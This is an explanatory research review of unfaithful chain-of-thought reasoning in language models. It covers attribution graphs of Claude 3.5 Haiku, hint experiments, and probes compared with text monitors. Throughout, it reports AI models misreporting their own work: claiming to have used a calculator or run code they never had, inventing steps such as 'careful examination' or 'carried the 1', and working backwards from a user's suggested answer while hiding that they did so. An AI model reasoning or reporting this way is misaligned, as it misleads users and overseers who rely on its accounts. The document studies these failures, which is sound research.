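When the prompt included the suggested answer, Claude wrote a different derivation. It first noted that the cosine is between −1 and 1, that multiplying it by 5 gives a number between −5 and 5, and that floor means rounding down. Then it wrote that cos(23423) ≈ 0.8, that five times this is about 4, and that the answer is 4, "confirming your calculation".

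In the graph, the 8 comes from the user's answer. Features for "4" and "5" combine with features for dividing by 5 to activate a "4/5 → 0.8" feature, which leads to "say 8". Claude in effect solved $5x = 4$ for $x$ and presented the solution as the cosine of 23423. Lindsey and colleagues classify this as motivated reasoning because Claude worked backwards from the answer it was supposed to check.

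Any cosine from 0.8 up to, but not including, 1 would have confirmed the user's answer, not just 0.8, because floor rounds down and floor(5x) is therefore 4 for every $x$ in that range. The model gave "8" a probability of 67%, "9" a probability of 13%, and "86", "84" and "866" about 6% between them, so at least 86% of the probability was on values that lead to 4. This doesn't identify the hint as the cause, because a model guessing without a hint might also favour 8s and 9s. The path through the division features is more specific evidence that the hint influenced the choice.

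The "5" features drew on both the 5 in the prompt and Claude's remark about multiplying by 5. The text uses that remark to set limits on the possible answer, but inside the network it helped supply the number to divide by. Part of the chain of thought served as working memory for a step it never describes. If deleting the remark changed the 0.8, the reasoning would count as faithful under a test of dependence.

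A text monitor that checks only whether the hint appears might also let this reply pass, because Claude does mention the user's answer. But Claude presents that answer as confirmed by its own calculation.

### Suppressing the features

To check this path in the original model, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "4", "5", "divide by 5", "4/5 → 0.8" and "say 8" feature groups one at a time. They set each group to −5 times its normal activation and looked at what the model would write after "cos(23423) ≈ 0."

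The probability of "8" fell from 67% to 9% in one of the five experiments and to about 1% or less in the other four. In three experiments, "4" became the most likely continuation, with probabilities of 80%, 89% and 97%. In the other two, the most likely continuations were "3" at 61% and "9" at 45%. The frequent 4s would make sense if blocking the division left the model to copy the suggested answer unchanged, but this is a guess, and Lindsey and colleagues don't discuss it.

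The results for "4", "5" and "divide by 5" are more informative than the result for "say 8". Suppressing "say 8" would make an 8 less likely however the model had arrived at it. But the cosine of 23423 doesn't depend on what the user got or on what Claude will multiply by next, so a model that was calculating it wouldn't have needed the other three features at this point.

The suppression was strong, and the researchers don't report what suppressing unrelated features equally strongly would do on this prompt. General damage seems an unlikely explanation, since the model still continued with ordinary digits. They also didn't replace one number's features with another's, as they had done with Texas and California, though they did make such a swap in another arithmetic case, where Claude was completing the year in a citation of the journal *Polymer*. Replacing the feature for adding numbers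 ending in 6 and 9 with one for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed the most likely year from 1995 to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues report suppression experiments only for the hinted cosine, so they found the path from 64 to 8 in a graph but did not test it by intervention.

### Changing the suggested answer

In another test, which needed no access to the network's internals, Lindsey and colleagues changed the answer the user claimed to have found and left the rest of each prompt the same.

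| Suggested answer | Cosine in Claude's text | Final answer, cosine | Square root in Claude's text | Final answer, square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 4 (original prompt) | 0.8 | 4 | 0.8 | 4 |

The stated cosine was always the suggested answer divided by five. The square root stayed at 0.8.

This result shows that Claude did not calculate the 0.8 it gave for the original prompt, because a model calculating the cosine would also have written 0.8 when the user suggested 1. The original answer alone left this in doubt, since the true cosine rounds to 0.8 and someone checking with a calculator could have taken Claude's figure for a rough but real calculation.

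The square-root prompt also contained a suggested 4 and a multiplication by 5, so the model could have reached 0.8 by the same backwards division. The graph showed no such path, but a graph can miss paths. Since the 0.8 stayed the same when the hint changed, the square-root path is the better explanation.

When the user gave a wrong hint for the square-root problem, Claude still got 4. With a hint of 1, it got 4, wrote "Wait, that's not 1 like you said", repeated the same steps and got 4 again. With a hint of 2, it also repeated the steps with identical results, then wrote that its original calculation had been incorrect and that the answer was 4. With a hint of 3, it agreed with the user that its first calculation was wrong, but still answered 4. Lindsey and colleagues call this tangent bizarre. Claude's remarks about an incorrect calculation were false, since nothing in the calculation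 had changed. A chain of thought can therefore match the computation at its most important step and misdescribe that step two lines later, so it is safer to judge individual steps than whole texts.

Someone who saw the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would probably have suspected division by five without any graph. The graph adds evidence that the division took place in the original run, before anyone changed the prompt. The evidence from the changed prompts doesn't rely on a transcoder, which may work differently from the model. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is more convincing than either result alone.

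### From graph to verdict

Researchers have to infer from an attribution graph that a chain of thought is unfaithful, and for the cosine problem with a hint, that inference needs six premises.

1. Claude's text presents 0.8 as the cosine of 23423 and derives the 4 from it. Anyone can check this by reading the reply.
2. The graph contains a path from the suggested 4, through a division by 5, to the 8.
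3. The researchers named the features on that path correctly. The changed hints support the names, because dividing each hint by five gives the value that Claude wrote.
4. The original model uses this path, and not just the replacement model from which the researchers computed the graph. The suppression experiments support this.
5. No calculation of the cosine also determined the digit. The changed hints support this too, since the stated cosine moved with them.
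6. Claude's text doesn't mention the division. This again takes only a reading.

If all six hold, the text fails in two senses. It lacks correspondence because the network derived 0.8 from 4, while the text derives 4 from 0.8. It also lacks disclosure because it omits that the supposed cosine came from the user's answer. The experiments don't show whether the final 4 depends on the text. The model may have multiplied the written 0.8 by five or copied the 4 from the user, and Lindsey and colleagues report no graph for that token.

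The premise about other calculations needs separate support because finding one path in a graph doesn't rule out others. Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt they studied. The division path shows that the hint contributed to the 8, but showing that the hint determined it required changing the hint.

The argument is shorter and weaker for the cosine without a hint. Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, which was false because it had none. The graph showed no internal calculation either, but whether we can conclude that Claude guessed depends on how likely the graph was to show such a calculation if there had been one.

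### How much an empty graph proves

Let $d$ be the probability that a graph reveals a calculation when the model has done one, and assume for simplicity that graphs never show calculations that did not happen. If the graph shows none, then

$$\text{odds of no calculation after looking} = \text{odds before looking} \times \frac{1}{1-d}$$

Suppose someone starts with a 50% probability that there was no calculation. An empty graph raises that probability to 57% if $d$ is 0.25, and to 91% if $d$ is 0.9. These values are illustrations, as nobody has measured $d$ for cosines.

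Some evidence suggests that $d$ is fairly high for simple arithmetic. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the expression (4 + 5) * 3, the graph contained a feature for 4 + 5, another that marked the 9 as an intermediate result, and another for 3 × 9. The square-root graph is equally clear.

The cosine of a five-digit number is harder to trace, because a transcoder can only show computations for which it has learned features, and few texts involve working out such a cosine. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their method loses information at each step and so does worse on long internal calculations. Even the graphs they chose to publish contain significant contributions from error terms.

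The best evidence that Claude guessed therefore comes from outside the graph. To find this cosine, the network would have had to subtract more than 3,700 full turns from the angle and then evaluate what was left, without writing anything down. The value it gave also has the wrong sign. The empty graph also supports this conclusion, but it would be weak evidence on a problem the model might well have been able to solve.

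Popular accounts tend to lose this distinction. Anthropic told general readers that its techniques reveal "no evidence at all" of the calculation. This is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that no calculation took place, and it omits the paper's warning about unseen computation. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news item about the research, the graph showed that the model "had simply guessed", which a graph cannot establish.

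The same asymmetry matters for safety. Lindsey and colleagues write that failing to find dangerous reasoning would justify only a "very modest update" towards believing a model is safe.

### Reservations and replications

Lindsey and colleagues describe the three cases as a proof of concept. They call the examples somewhat artificial and suggest applying the method to unfaithful reasoning that arises in ordinary use.

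They also knew roughly what to look for. A user's suggested answer is an obvious influence to check for, and a cosine that the model can't work out is an obvious place to look for its effect. An auditor examining an unfamiliar reply has no such guide to which token to trace. The team had also not extended the method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens. A short problem with one difficult digit and an instruction to be brief suits these limits very well.

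The largest gap in the explanation is why the model worked from the user's suggested answer. The graph shows the suggested 4 going into a division, but not what caused the model to look back at it. Lindsey and colleagues conjecture that features for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or for using hints may be involved, but they could not check because their graphs don't trace the causes of attention.

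For the same reason, the cases don't show why Claude followed the hint on the cosine but not on the square root. The natural explanation is that it could find the root of 64 but not the cosine. However, the problems also differ in the function and in the size of the number, and one pair of problems can't show which difference mattered.

No published work appears to replicate the three cases on another model. Other researchers have tested the general method or applied it to different behaviour. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* that cross-layer transcoders found meaningful structure when its researchers repeated the approach on one simple mechanism. Anthropic has used its open tools to study multi-step reasoning and multilingual behaviour in two small models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. The tutorial listed in PyPI's *Attribution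 graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* reproduces some of Lindsey and colleagues' findings, but none of the demonstrations listed with it is labelled as covering chains of thought. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) studies motivated reasoning, but with probes instead of attribution graphs, so it doesn't test whether other models divide a suggested answer by five.

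## Fabricated calculation on problems the model does not solve

A fabricated calculation is text that reports a calculation the model did not do, either in its earlier text or inside the network. The clearest example so far is Claude 3.5 Haiku's statement that a calculator had given −0.8939 as the cosine of 23423. A fabricated calculation can still end in the right number, because the definition depends on where the number came from.

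Lindsey and colleagues took the word "bullshitting" from Frankfurt, who says that a bullshitter ignores the truth, unlike a liar, who keeps track of it to lead people away from it.

This indifference implies that the model would have made the same statement had the truth been different, which researchers can check. The cosine suits this test because it changes a lot from one whole number to the next. For 23422, 23423 and 23424 radians, the cosines are about −0.14, 0.76 and 0.96, and the answers to the full problem (five times the cosine, rounded down) are −1, 3 and 4. The model's answers would follow these changes if it calculated the cosine, but not if it only guessed common digits. Lindsey and colleagues report changing the user's suggested answer but not the angle, so this test remains to be done for the reply without a hint.

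### Lies, slips and guesses

Several other things look similar on the page.

| Case | Example | Origin of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated calculation | "Using a calculator, cos(23423) ≈ -0.8939" | No calculation of this cosine, as far as anyone can tell |
| Lie | A model works out 0.755 and writes 0.8 to please the user | A calculation whose result the model conceals |
| Arithmetic slip | 7 × 8 = 54 | The multiplication, done wrongly |
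| Educated guess | "I can't work this out, but values near 1 and −1 are the most common" | General knowledge, presented as such |
| Right answer, wrong method | 36 + 59 = 95, "carried the 1" | An addition, done in another way |

Claude's figure of −0.8939 was probably not a lie about the cosine, because Claude would have needed the true value to conceal it. The remark about the calculator is harder to classify. It would be a lie if the network represented that it had no calculator and Claude wrote the opposite to mislead the user, but Lindsey and colleagues report no test of this.

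An educated guess becomes a fabricated calculation when the model presents it as a calculated result. Claude may well have used some statistical knowledge about cosines, and it could have reported that fairly by answering "probably 0.8 or 0.9, give or take a sign". Instead, it gave an answer to four decimal places and claimed to have used a calculator.

The reply to the prompt with a hint also contains a fabricated calculation, because the model did not carry out the calculation it reported. It instead divided 4 by 5 and presented the result as a cosine.

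### The cosine, worked out

The problem can be solved with pencil and paper:

1. Divide 23423 by 2π, which is about 6.2831853. The result is about 3727.89, so the angle contains 3,727 full turns.
2. Multiply 3,727 by 6.2831853 to get about 23417.432, and subtract this from 23423. About 5.568 is left.
3. This is 0.715 short of another full turn. An angle and its negative have the same cosine, so the cosine of 0.715 is the one to find.
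4. For small angles, the cosine is close to 1 − x²/2 + x⁴/24. Here that is 1 − 0.256 + 0.011 = 0.755.
5. Five times 0.755 is about 3.78, which rounds down to 3.

The second step needs care because it multiplies any error in 2π by 3,727. Someone who used 3.14 for π would get 3,729 turns with a remainder of 4.88, a cosine of about 0.17, and a final answer of 0.

The problem is much easier if the angle is in degrees. Sixty-five full turns make 23,400 degrees, which leaves 23. The cosine of 23 degrees is about 0.921, which makes the final answer 4, so a user who "worked it out by hand and got 4" could have been right in degrees. Both of Claude's replies would still have the wrong cosine, since neither −0.8939 nor 0.8 is close to 0.921.

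A language model can in principle do each of the written steps, because each breaks down into operations on a few digits and the text can hold the intermediate results. Lindsey and colleagues write that Claude can't compute this cosine, "at least not directly", so "too hard" here means too hard for one forward pass. The prompt had asked Claude to be brief, and Claude had written down none of the work, so it had to produce the digit after "0." in a single pass. Claude 3.5 Haiku might have made a mistake in the long multiplication, but it could have tried, or told the user that it couldn't give a value.

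### A correct sum with a false explanation

Adding 36 and 59 is easy enough for one forward pass. Claude gave the correct sum and, when asked to explain it, described the school method of carrying the 1.

The graph for the answer 95 contains no carrying. On the path that estimates the size of the sum, features for "add something near 57" lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to "the sum is near 92". On the path for the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to "the sum ends in 5". The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

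Claude's account of its method was false, but the network did add the two numbers. Features like these respond across many different sums, so the result depends on the inputs, unlike a guessed cosine. Someone who applied the definition to each clause separately could still call "carried the 1" a fabricated step. That judgment depends on how detailed the text's claim is. A false method is a less serious fault than a fabricated calculation for anyone who only needs the sum, but it would matter more to someone trying to predict Claude's mistakes. The school method suggests errors in carrying, while the mechanism in the graph could also fail if the rough estimate were too far off.

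Claude wrote the explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have helped produce it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch comes from training. A model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations people have written, but it learns to add through whatever adjustments to the network give correct sums, so its explanation need not match its method.

### When the written steps do the work

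If Claude had written out the column addition before giving the sum, it might actually have computed the sum by carrying. Two studies of written arithmetic have examined models' internal features for signs of this.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used chains of equations such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2, with the question A = ?. All values were single digits. The prompt included three worked examples showing how to write out the solution, and the models solved nearly all the problems. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every token position, layer and variable to read the variable's value from the activations. They trained each probe on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others, and no expression such as 1 + 2 appeared in both sets.

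The table gives the results for this kind of problem in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

| Variable | Steps needed | Best probe accuracy before the reasoning, % | Best probe accuracy during the reasoning, % | Where accuracy first passes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 50.6 | 100 | "C = 3" |
| B | 2 | 22.6 | 100 | "B = 5" |
| A | 3 | 18.1 | 100 | "A = 6" |

Each value became readable in the equation that stated it, typically a few tokens before the digit itself. Before the reasoning began, the probes identified the one-step value about half the time, but for the three-step value they did little better than guessing among ten digits. Kudo and colleagues found the same order in nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, using two-step problems. When they added an equation that the answer didn't require, the probes never read its value with more than 44% accuracy,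 which suggests that the models mostly didn't compute it.

To test whether the model used these values, the researchers also copied activations from a run on one problem into a run on another, left the text unchanged, and checked whether the model now gave the first problem's answer. They did this separately for each equation and each group of four layers. Replacing activations in the written reasoning often changed the final answer, but replacing them in the problem statement had little effect. To change the 5 in "B = 5", for example, they had to replace the activations on the line "B = 2 + 3" in the reasoning. The same equation in the question had almost no influence by then, although it had a weak influence in some models outside the Qwen family.

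This is good evidence that the answers depended on the written steps, and the timing of the values suggests that the steps also matched the computation. But the worked examples showed the models exactly what to write, and each step was a sum of two single digits. The study shows that written calculation can reflect the model's actual computation when every step fits easily into a forward pass. It doesn't show how often this happens when a model reasons in its own words.

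In problems that Llama 3.2, the smallest model, got wrong, the probe had often read the correct value at an earlier token, but the model then wrote a different digit. In these arithmetic slips, the model had apparently done the calculation but failed to write the result. In a fabricated calculation, it would not have computed the correct value at all.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, used longer sums and let the model choose its own words. The study tested Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developers have published intermediate versions from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Dalton compared a first version trained to imitate example answers, a second trained further on preferences between answers, and a final version trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Dalton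 gave each version 128 additions at each length (two, four and six digits), asking once for the answer alone and once for step-by-step reasoning.

| Version | Problems compared | Accuracy, answer only, % | Accuracy, written reasoning, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 383 | 79.1 | 84.1 |
| Second | 312 | 83.3 | 80.8 |
| Final | 291 | 86.9 | 93.1 |

Only the final version's gain was statistically reliable, and a direct comparison didn't show that it gained more than the first version. The figures also leave out every problem on which the model failed to finish either reply within 2,048 tokens. For the final version, this removed about half of the six-digit problems, so the table provides little evidence about what happens when a written calculation runs too long.

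Recall of post-training data can't explain the longer sums. Dalton searched about 2.6 million post-training records and found 76 of 98 two-digit equations, but only one of 98 four-digit equations (9999 + 1 = 10000) and no six-digit equations. The missing equations could still have appeared in the earlier training data.

To test whether the text itself was useful, Dalton gave each version the reasoning the others had written for the same 77 problems. All three versions answered more accurately with the final version's reasoning than with reasoning from the first or second. The text itself therefore improved the answers, although a model given a finished derivation may be copying its result instead of calculating from it.

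The evidence about individual carries is mixed. Probes recovered the carry for each column from the activations about equally well in the first and final versions. But when Dalton tried to switch a carry from 0 to 1 inside the network, the rest of the sum rarely changed as it should have. One method, which learns which part of the activations to swap, produced the predicted answer in 1 of 64 test pairs for the first version and 8 of 64 for the final one. Replacing the activations just before the relevant column never produced it in 64 pairs.

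Blocking access to the written carries had a clearer effect. Dalton let the model continue a derivation while preventing it from attending to chosen lines. Hiding the line that used a carry did no more harm than hiding a random line, probably because the line before it also contained the carry. In the final version, which covered 51 four-digit problems, hiding both lines changed the relevant digit more often than hiding two random lines. Hiding the lines also disturbed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the harm didn't come only from losing the carry.

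Olmo's written carries therefore seem to have been part of how it reached its answers, while Claude's "carried the 1" described something that had not happened. The wording is nearly the same, so a reader of the text alone couldn't tell the two cases apart. Dalton's failed interventions are also a reason not to infer fabrication too quickly. The model got most of these sums right and its activations contained the carries, yet the usual methods couldn't show how it used them.

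### Unjustified steps in hard mathematics

Lindsey and colleagues designed their prompts to elicit a fabricated calculation. Researchers have also found similar text in responses to ordinary questions, but they examined only the outputs, not how the network produced them.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for "unfaithful illogical shortcuts" in solutions to 215 problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for university students. They tested six models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba and kept only solutions with a correct final answer. A language model then picked out the steps the written argument relied on and answered eight yes/no questions about each, including whether the step was plainly invalid and whether the solution stated that it was invalid. The researchers reviewed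 the flagged cases by hand.

One problem is to find the positive integers n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for n = 1. For n = 2, it tried a = 1 and b = 2, which didn't work. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any n ≥ 2, and answered that only n = 1 works.

The answer is correct, but a single failed example doesn't rule out the infinitely many other cases. A short argument does. If n is 3 or more, then b must be even, which forces a and then c to be even too. Halving all three gives a smaller solution, and repeating the argument would shrink the numbers forever, which is impossible for positive integers. For n = 2, a similar argument works with divisibility by 3. Claude's solution contains no such argument. It mentions a "careful examination" in place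 of a proof, just as it mentioned a calculator in place of computing the cosine.

To test whether the models were taking shortcuts because they remembered the answers from their training data, Arcuschin and colleagues ran the procedure on the 2024 exam, which was published after that data ended. It flagged 17 cases, and the researchers confirmed 14 of them by hand. The shortcuts were also not random. When models retried a problem with a confirmed shortcut, 65% of the new solutions contained one, compared with a baseline of 18.8%.

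The strongest models also identified the faulty steps as illogical when shown them in a separate conversation. Arcuschin and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were aware of the errors, which seems too strong. A model that can find a flaw when asked about it may not have represented the flaw while writing the step, just as people miss mistakes in their own proofs that they would notice in someone else's. Probing the activations at the faulty step could help settle this, but the study did not do so.

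The paper used probes only for a separate experiment, in which models compared two things in both orders, for example whether one place is south of another and then whether the second is south of the first. On 13.49% of 4,834 pairs, GPT-4o-mini was consistently biased towards the same answer in both orders and gave reasons to support it. The probes suggested that the activations partly encoded the bias before the reasoning began. This evidence is about yes/no answers and doesn't extend to the Putnam solutions.

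For all three developers, models trained to reason at length before answering took fewer shortcuts than ordinary models. Using a stronger judging model widened the gap from 17.1 to 18.7 percentage points. The researchers still expect such shortcuts to persist, because this training typically rewards correct final answers, not valid steps. The paper first appeared in March 2025 and tested models that are now old, so its rates shouldn't be applied to current ones.

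### Code that never ran

Claims to have run code are easier to check than claims to have examined constraints, because a model either had a tool for running code or didn't. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code although it had no such tool. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found the same behaviour in users' conversations. In four conversations it cites, the model invented output and presented it as the result of running a program. Users challenged some of the fabricated actions in these conversations but not others.

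The paper separates these from replies in which the model gives the result of a short piece of code without saying how it got it. Such a reply contains no false claim, and for trivial code the result is probably right, but the user still can't tell that no program ran.

When the code is available, researchers can run it and compare its output with the one the model stated. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) did this and found outputs that the models had predicted but presented as observed. One stated output differed from the real one in the seventh digit, so the model couldn't have copied it from a run of the same program. A number that close is unlikely to be an arbitrary guess, so the model may have done much of the calculation itself and invented only the execution. In another case, the stated output matched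 the correct option in the test but not the output of the model's own code, so a grader who checked only the answer would have marked it correct. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, also claimed a "numerical verification" that it had never run.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes a task in which models had to report how many items a string contained. In 434 of 697 incorrect replies (62%), the reported number didn't follow from the visible reasoning. Some of these replies described a count without doing one, and some confirmed a number that had appeared before any counting began. But the 434 also include replies whose reasoning broke off or contradicted the answer, so the share of fabricated calculations must be below 62%. For some models, the visible text was only a summary of hidden reasoning, where the counting may have taken place.

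One reply in that study did not fabricate a count. A leading model gave up its tally at 93 and wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", adding that it had no precise way to verify this. The correct number was 198, so the model had evidently got it some way other than by the tally.

The opposite problem arises when a model does have a code tool. *From Proof to Program* (2025) studied models that used one to solve mathematics problems and found that they often substituted a program's output for a derivation. This happened in 54.3% of the solutions that the researchers had classed as high-risk. Weaker models tended to leave a clue such as "one numerically finds", but GPT-5 gave no sign of the substitution. A check of the tool's records would confirm that the calculations in these solutions were real, but the written arguments still didn't establish the results.

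## Motivated reasoning: when a hint decides the answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku divided a user's suggested answer, 4, by 5 and called the result a cosine. An attribution graph showed that the suggestion was an input to this calculation, but the graph covers only one digit in one reply. To study motivated reasoning across thousands of replies, researchers mostly compare a model's answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint.

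### Motivated, resistant and aligned replies

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin turn this comparison into a definition. Let $a_0$ be the model's answer without the hint, $h$ the option the hint suggests, and $a_h$ the model's answer with the hint.

- A reply is *motivated* if $a_0 \neq h$ and $a_h = h$. The model switched to the hinted option.
- It is *resistant* if $a_0 \neq h$ and $a_h = a_0$. The model kept its own answer.
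- It is *aligned* if $a_0 = h$ and $a_h = h$. The model agreed with the hint but would have given that answer anyway.

Occasionally a model switches to an option that the hint didn't suggest, and such replies fit none of the categories.

Suppose three models must choose the acceleration of a ball at the top of a vertical throw. The options are (A) zero, (B) 9.8 m/s² downwards, (C) 9.8 m/s² upwards, and (D) that it depends on the ball's mass. The correct answer is B, because gravity acts on the ball the whole time. The hint is that an expert favours A.

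| | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | B | A | Motivated |
| Model 2 | B | B | Resistant |
| Model 3 | A | A | Aligned |

Models 1 and 3 could both write that the ball stops for an instant at the top, that something at rest isn't accelerating, and that the answer is therefore A. Model 3 has a common misconception about physics, while Model 1 adopted it because of the hint. Their replies could match word for word, but the difference would show in their replies to another prompt. Model 2's reply is easy to classify because its final answer isn't the hinted one.

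The hint can also be right. If Model 3 switched to B because an expert favoured B, its reply would be motivated and correct.

This definition requires less evidence than the attribution graph provided. Meeting it shows that the hint changed the answer, but not that the model worked backwards from the hint. The definition also applies only when researchers can remove the influence. Arcuschin and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning on realistic prompts with no planted hint, where there is no obvious neutral version of the prompt for comparison.

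### How often models mention a hint

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) drew wide attention to motivated replies that leave the hint out. The researchers gave six kinds of hint to two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before they answer. As Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*, when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in only 25% of replies and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. In a further experiment, reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, but the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

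Young repeated the test with the same six kinds of hint on twelve open reasoning models. The 498 questions came from MMLU and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the hint influenced the answer in 10,276 replies. The share of these replies that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method and family predicted this rate better than its size did.

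Chen and colleagues reported a rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The new study also tested that model, and even the lowest rate among its twelve models was slightly higher. Part of the gap could come from how the studies judged the replies, since such rates depend heavily on the automatic classifier.

A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers that followed. Young infers that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that final answers are usually short and leave out most of the reasoning. A keyword such as "professor" also shows only that a text mentions the hint, not that it describes the hint as changing the answer.

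Chua and Evans found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) that reasoning models mentioned hints significantly more often than ordinary models did, even after a correction for false positives. They suspect that rewards based on fixed rules encourage this, but they lacked technical documentation for some of the models.

These rates measure disclosure in replies that the hint influenced. A reader can't use them to tell whether a single reply that agrees with the hint but doesn't mention it is motivated or aligned. Mirtaheri and Belkin tried to make that distinction from the model's activations.

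### Three models, four datasets, three hints

Mirtaheri and Belkin tested Qwen-3-8B in thinking mode, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B. They used 3,200 training questions and 800 test questions from each of MMLU, AQuA and CommonsenseQA, and 800 and 200 from ARC-Challenge. They posed each question once without a hint and once with a hint towards each of its options. A question with four options produced four hinted prompts, one of which suggested the answer the model had given without a hint.

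| Type of hint | What the prompt contains | How often replies were motivated |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | "The answer is (A)", placed in the prompt as the model's own earlier reply | Most often |
| Sycophancy | A line reporting that an expert indicates A | Less often |
| Metadata | A tag named "correct-choice" that contains A | Least often |

Young's models also acknowledged consistency hints least often, in 35.5% of cases. The two studies used different models, but together they suggest that the most effective hints may also be the hardest to notice in the text.

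The models followed hints least often on AQuA, the algebra problems, and much more often on CommonsenseQA. Algebra was the hardest task in Lanham and colleagues' experiments, so harder questions don't simply make a model more likely to follow a hint. The difference may arise because a calculation leaves little room for a hint to change the answer, whereas a common-sense question often has several defensible options.

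### The Recursive Feature Machine

To tell motivated from aligned replies, Mirtaheri and Belkin trained a type of probe called a Recursive Feature Machine on the residual stream. It scores a new activation vector by its similarity to labelled examples. The similarity of two vectors $x$ and $x'$ is given by the kernel

$$K_M(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sqrt{(x-x')^{T} M\,(x-x')}\right)$$

where $L$ controls how fast similarity falls with distance, and the matrix $M$ determines how much each direction counts. Suppose $L$ is 1 and two vectors differ by 3 units in a single direction. If $M$ gives this direction a weight of 1, their similarity is $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05. With a weight of 0, their similarity is 1, and the probe treats the two vectors as identical.

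The score for a new vector is a weighted sum of its similarities to the $N$ training examples:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\, K_M(x_i, x)$$

Training alternates between two steps. The first keeps $M$ fixed and finds the weights $\alpha_i$ that best fit the labels. The second measures how the score changes when each training vector moves slightly, and builds a new matrix from these gradients:

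$$M_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla f(x_i)\, \nabla f(x_i)^{T}$$

Directions that strongly affect the score gain weight, and the others lose it. After ten rounds, the probe relies mainly on the few directions that best predict the label.

Linear probes usually did worse, especially on activations from before the reasoning. This may be because the label depends on whether the hinted option matches the one the model would have chosen. A match needn't correspond to any single direction in the activations, so a linear probe could miss it. The exception was Llama, where linear probes did better once the reasoning was complete.

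### Before and after the reasoning

Mirtaheri and Belkin compared the probe with a text monitor based on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. They gave the monitor the prompt with its hint, a description of the hint, the chain of thought and the final answer. They asked it to judge whether the model would have chosen a different answer without the hint, and to give a score between 0 and 1. For the expert and metadata hints, they excluded every reply that contained the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata", so that neither detector could rely on an open admission.

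The researchers first probed the activations from just before the model wrote its first token of reasoning. The probe separated motivated from aligned replies about as well as the monitor did, although the monitor could read the whole reply. They also tested whether the probe could separate motivated replies from both aligned and resistant ones before the model had written anything, which would be more useful in practice. The average AUC on this task ranged from 0.65 to 0.82 across models, datasets and types of hint.

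Probes on the activations at the end of the reasoning outperformed the monitor, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and by a smaller margin for Llama. In one case, Qwen answered A to a science question but switched to B when a metadata tag contained B. Its reasoning defended B without mentioning the tag. The monitor judged the reply not to be motivated, while the probe gave it a score of 0.954.

### Does the probe know more than a reader could?

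Mirtaheri and Belkin conclude that activations reveal motivated reasoning more reliably than text monitoring does. Their results show that the activations contain information GPT-5-nano didn't get from the text, but it is less clear whether a better monitor could have found that information in the text.

The probe learned from thousands of labelled replies, while GPT-5-nano was given only instructions. The researchers also trained a separate probe for each combination of model, dataset and hint type, and tested it on new questions of the same kind. A text classifier trained on the same labels would be a fairer comparison.

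A stronger monitor could also benefit from knowing the correct answers. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly without a hint, and that right and wrong hints are equally likely to sway it.

1. In 100 of the 400 hinted prompts, the hint matches the model's own answer. If the model sticks to that answer, these replies are aligned, and the hint is wrong in 20 of them.
2. In the other 300, the hint suggests a different option. When the model's own answer was right, all 240 of these hints are wrong. When it was wrong, 20 hints are right and 40 are wrong. In total, 280 of the 300 hints are wrong.
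3. A detector that calls a reply motivated whenever the hinted option is wrong would therefore catch 93% of the motivated replies and flag 20% of the aligned ones.

Counting ties as half, this detector has an AUC of 0.87 without reading any reasoning. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the monitor's size matters so much, since a model that can solve more of the questions has a better clue. The same clue might help the probe if the activations partly encode whether the hinted option is right. Mirtaheri and Belkin note that correct hints may be processed differently from misleading ones and leave this for future work.

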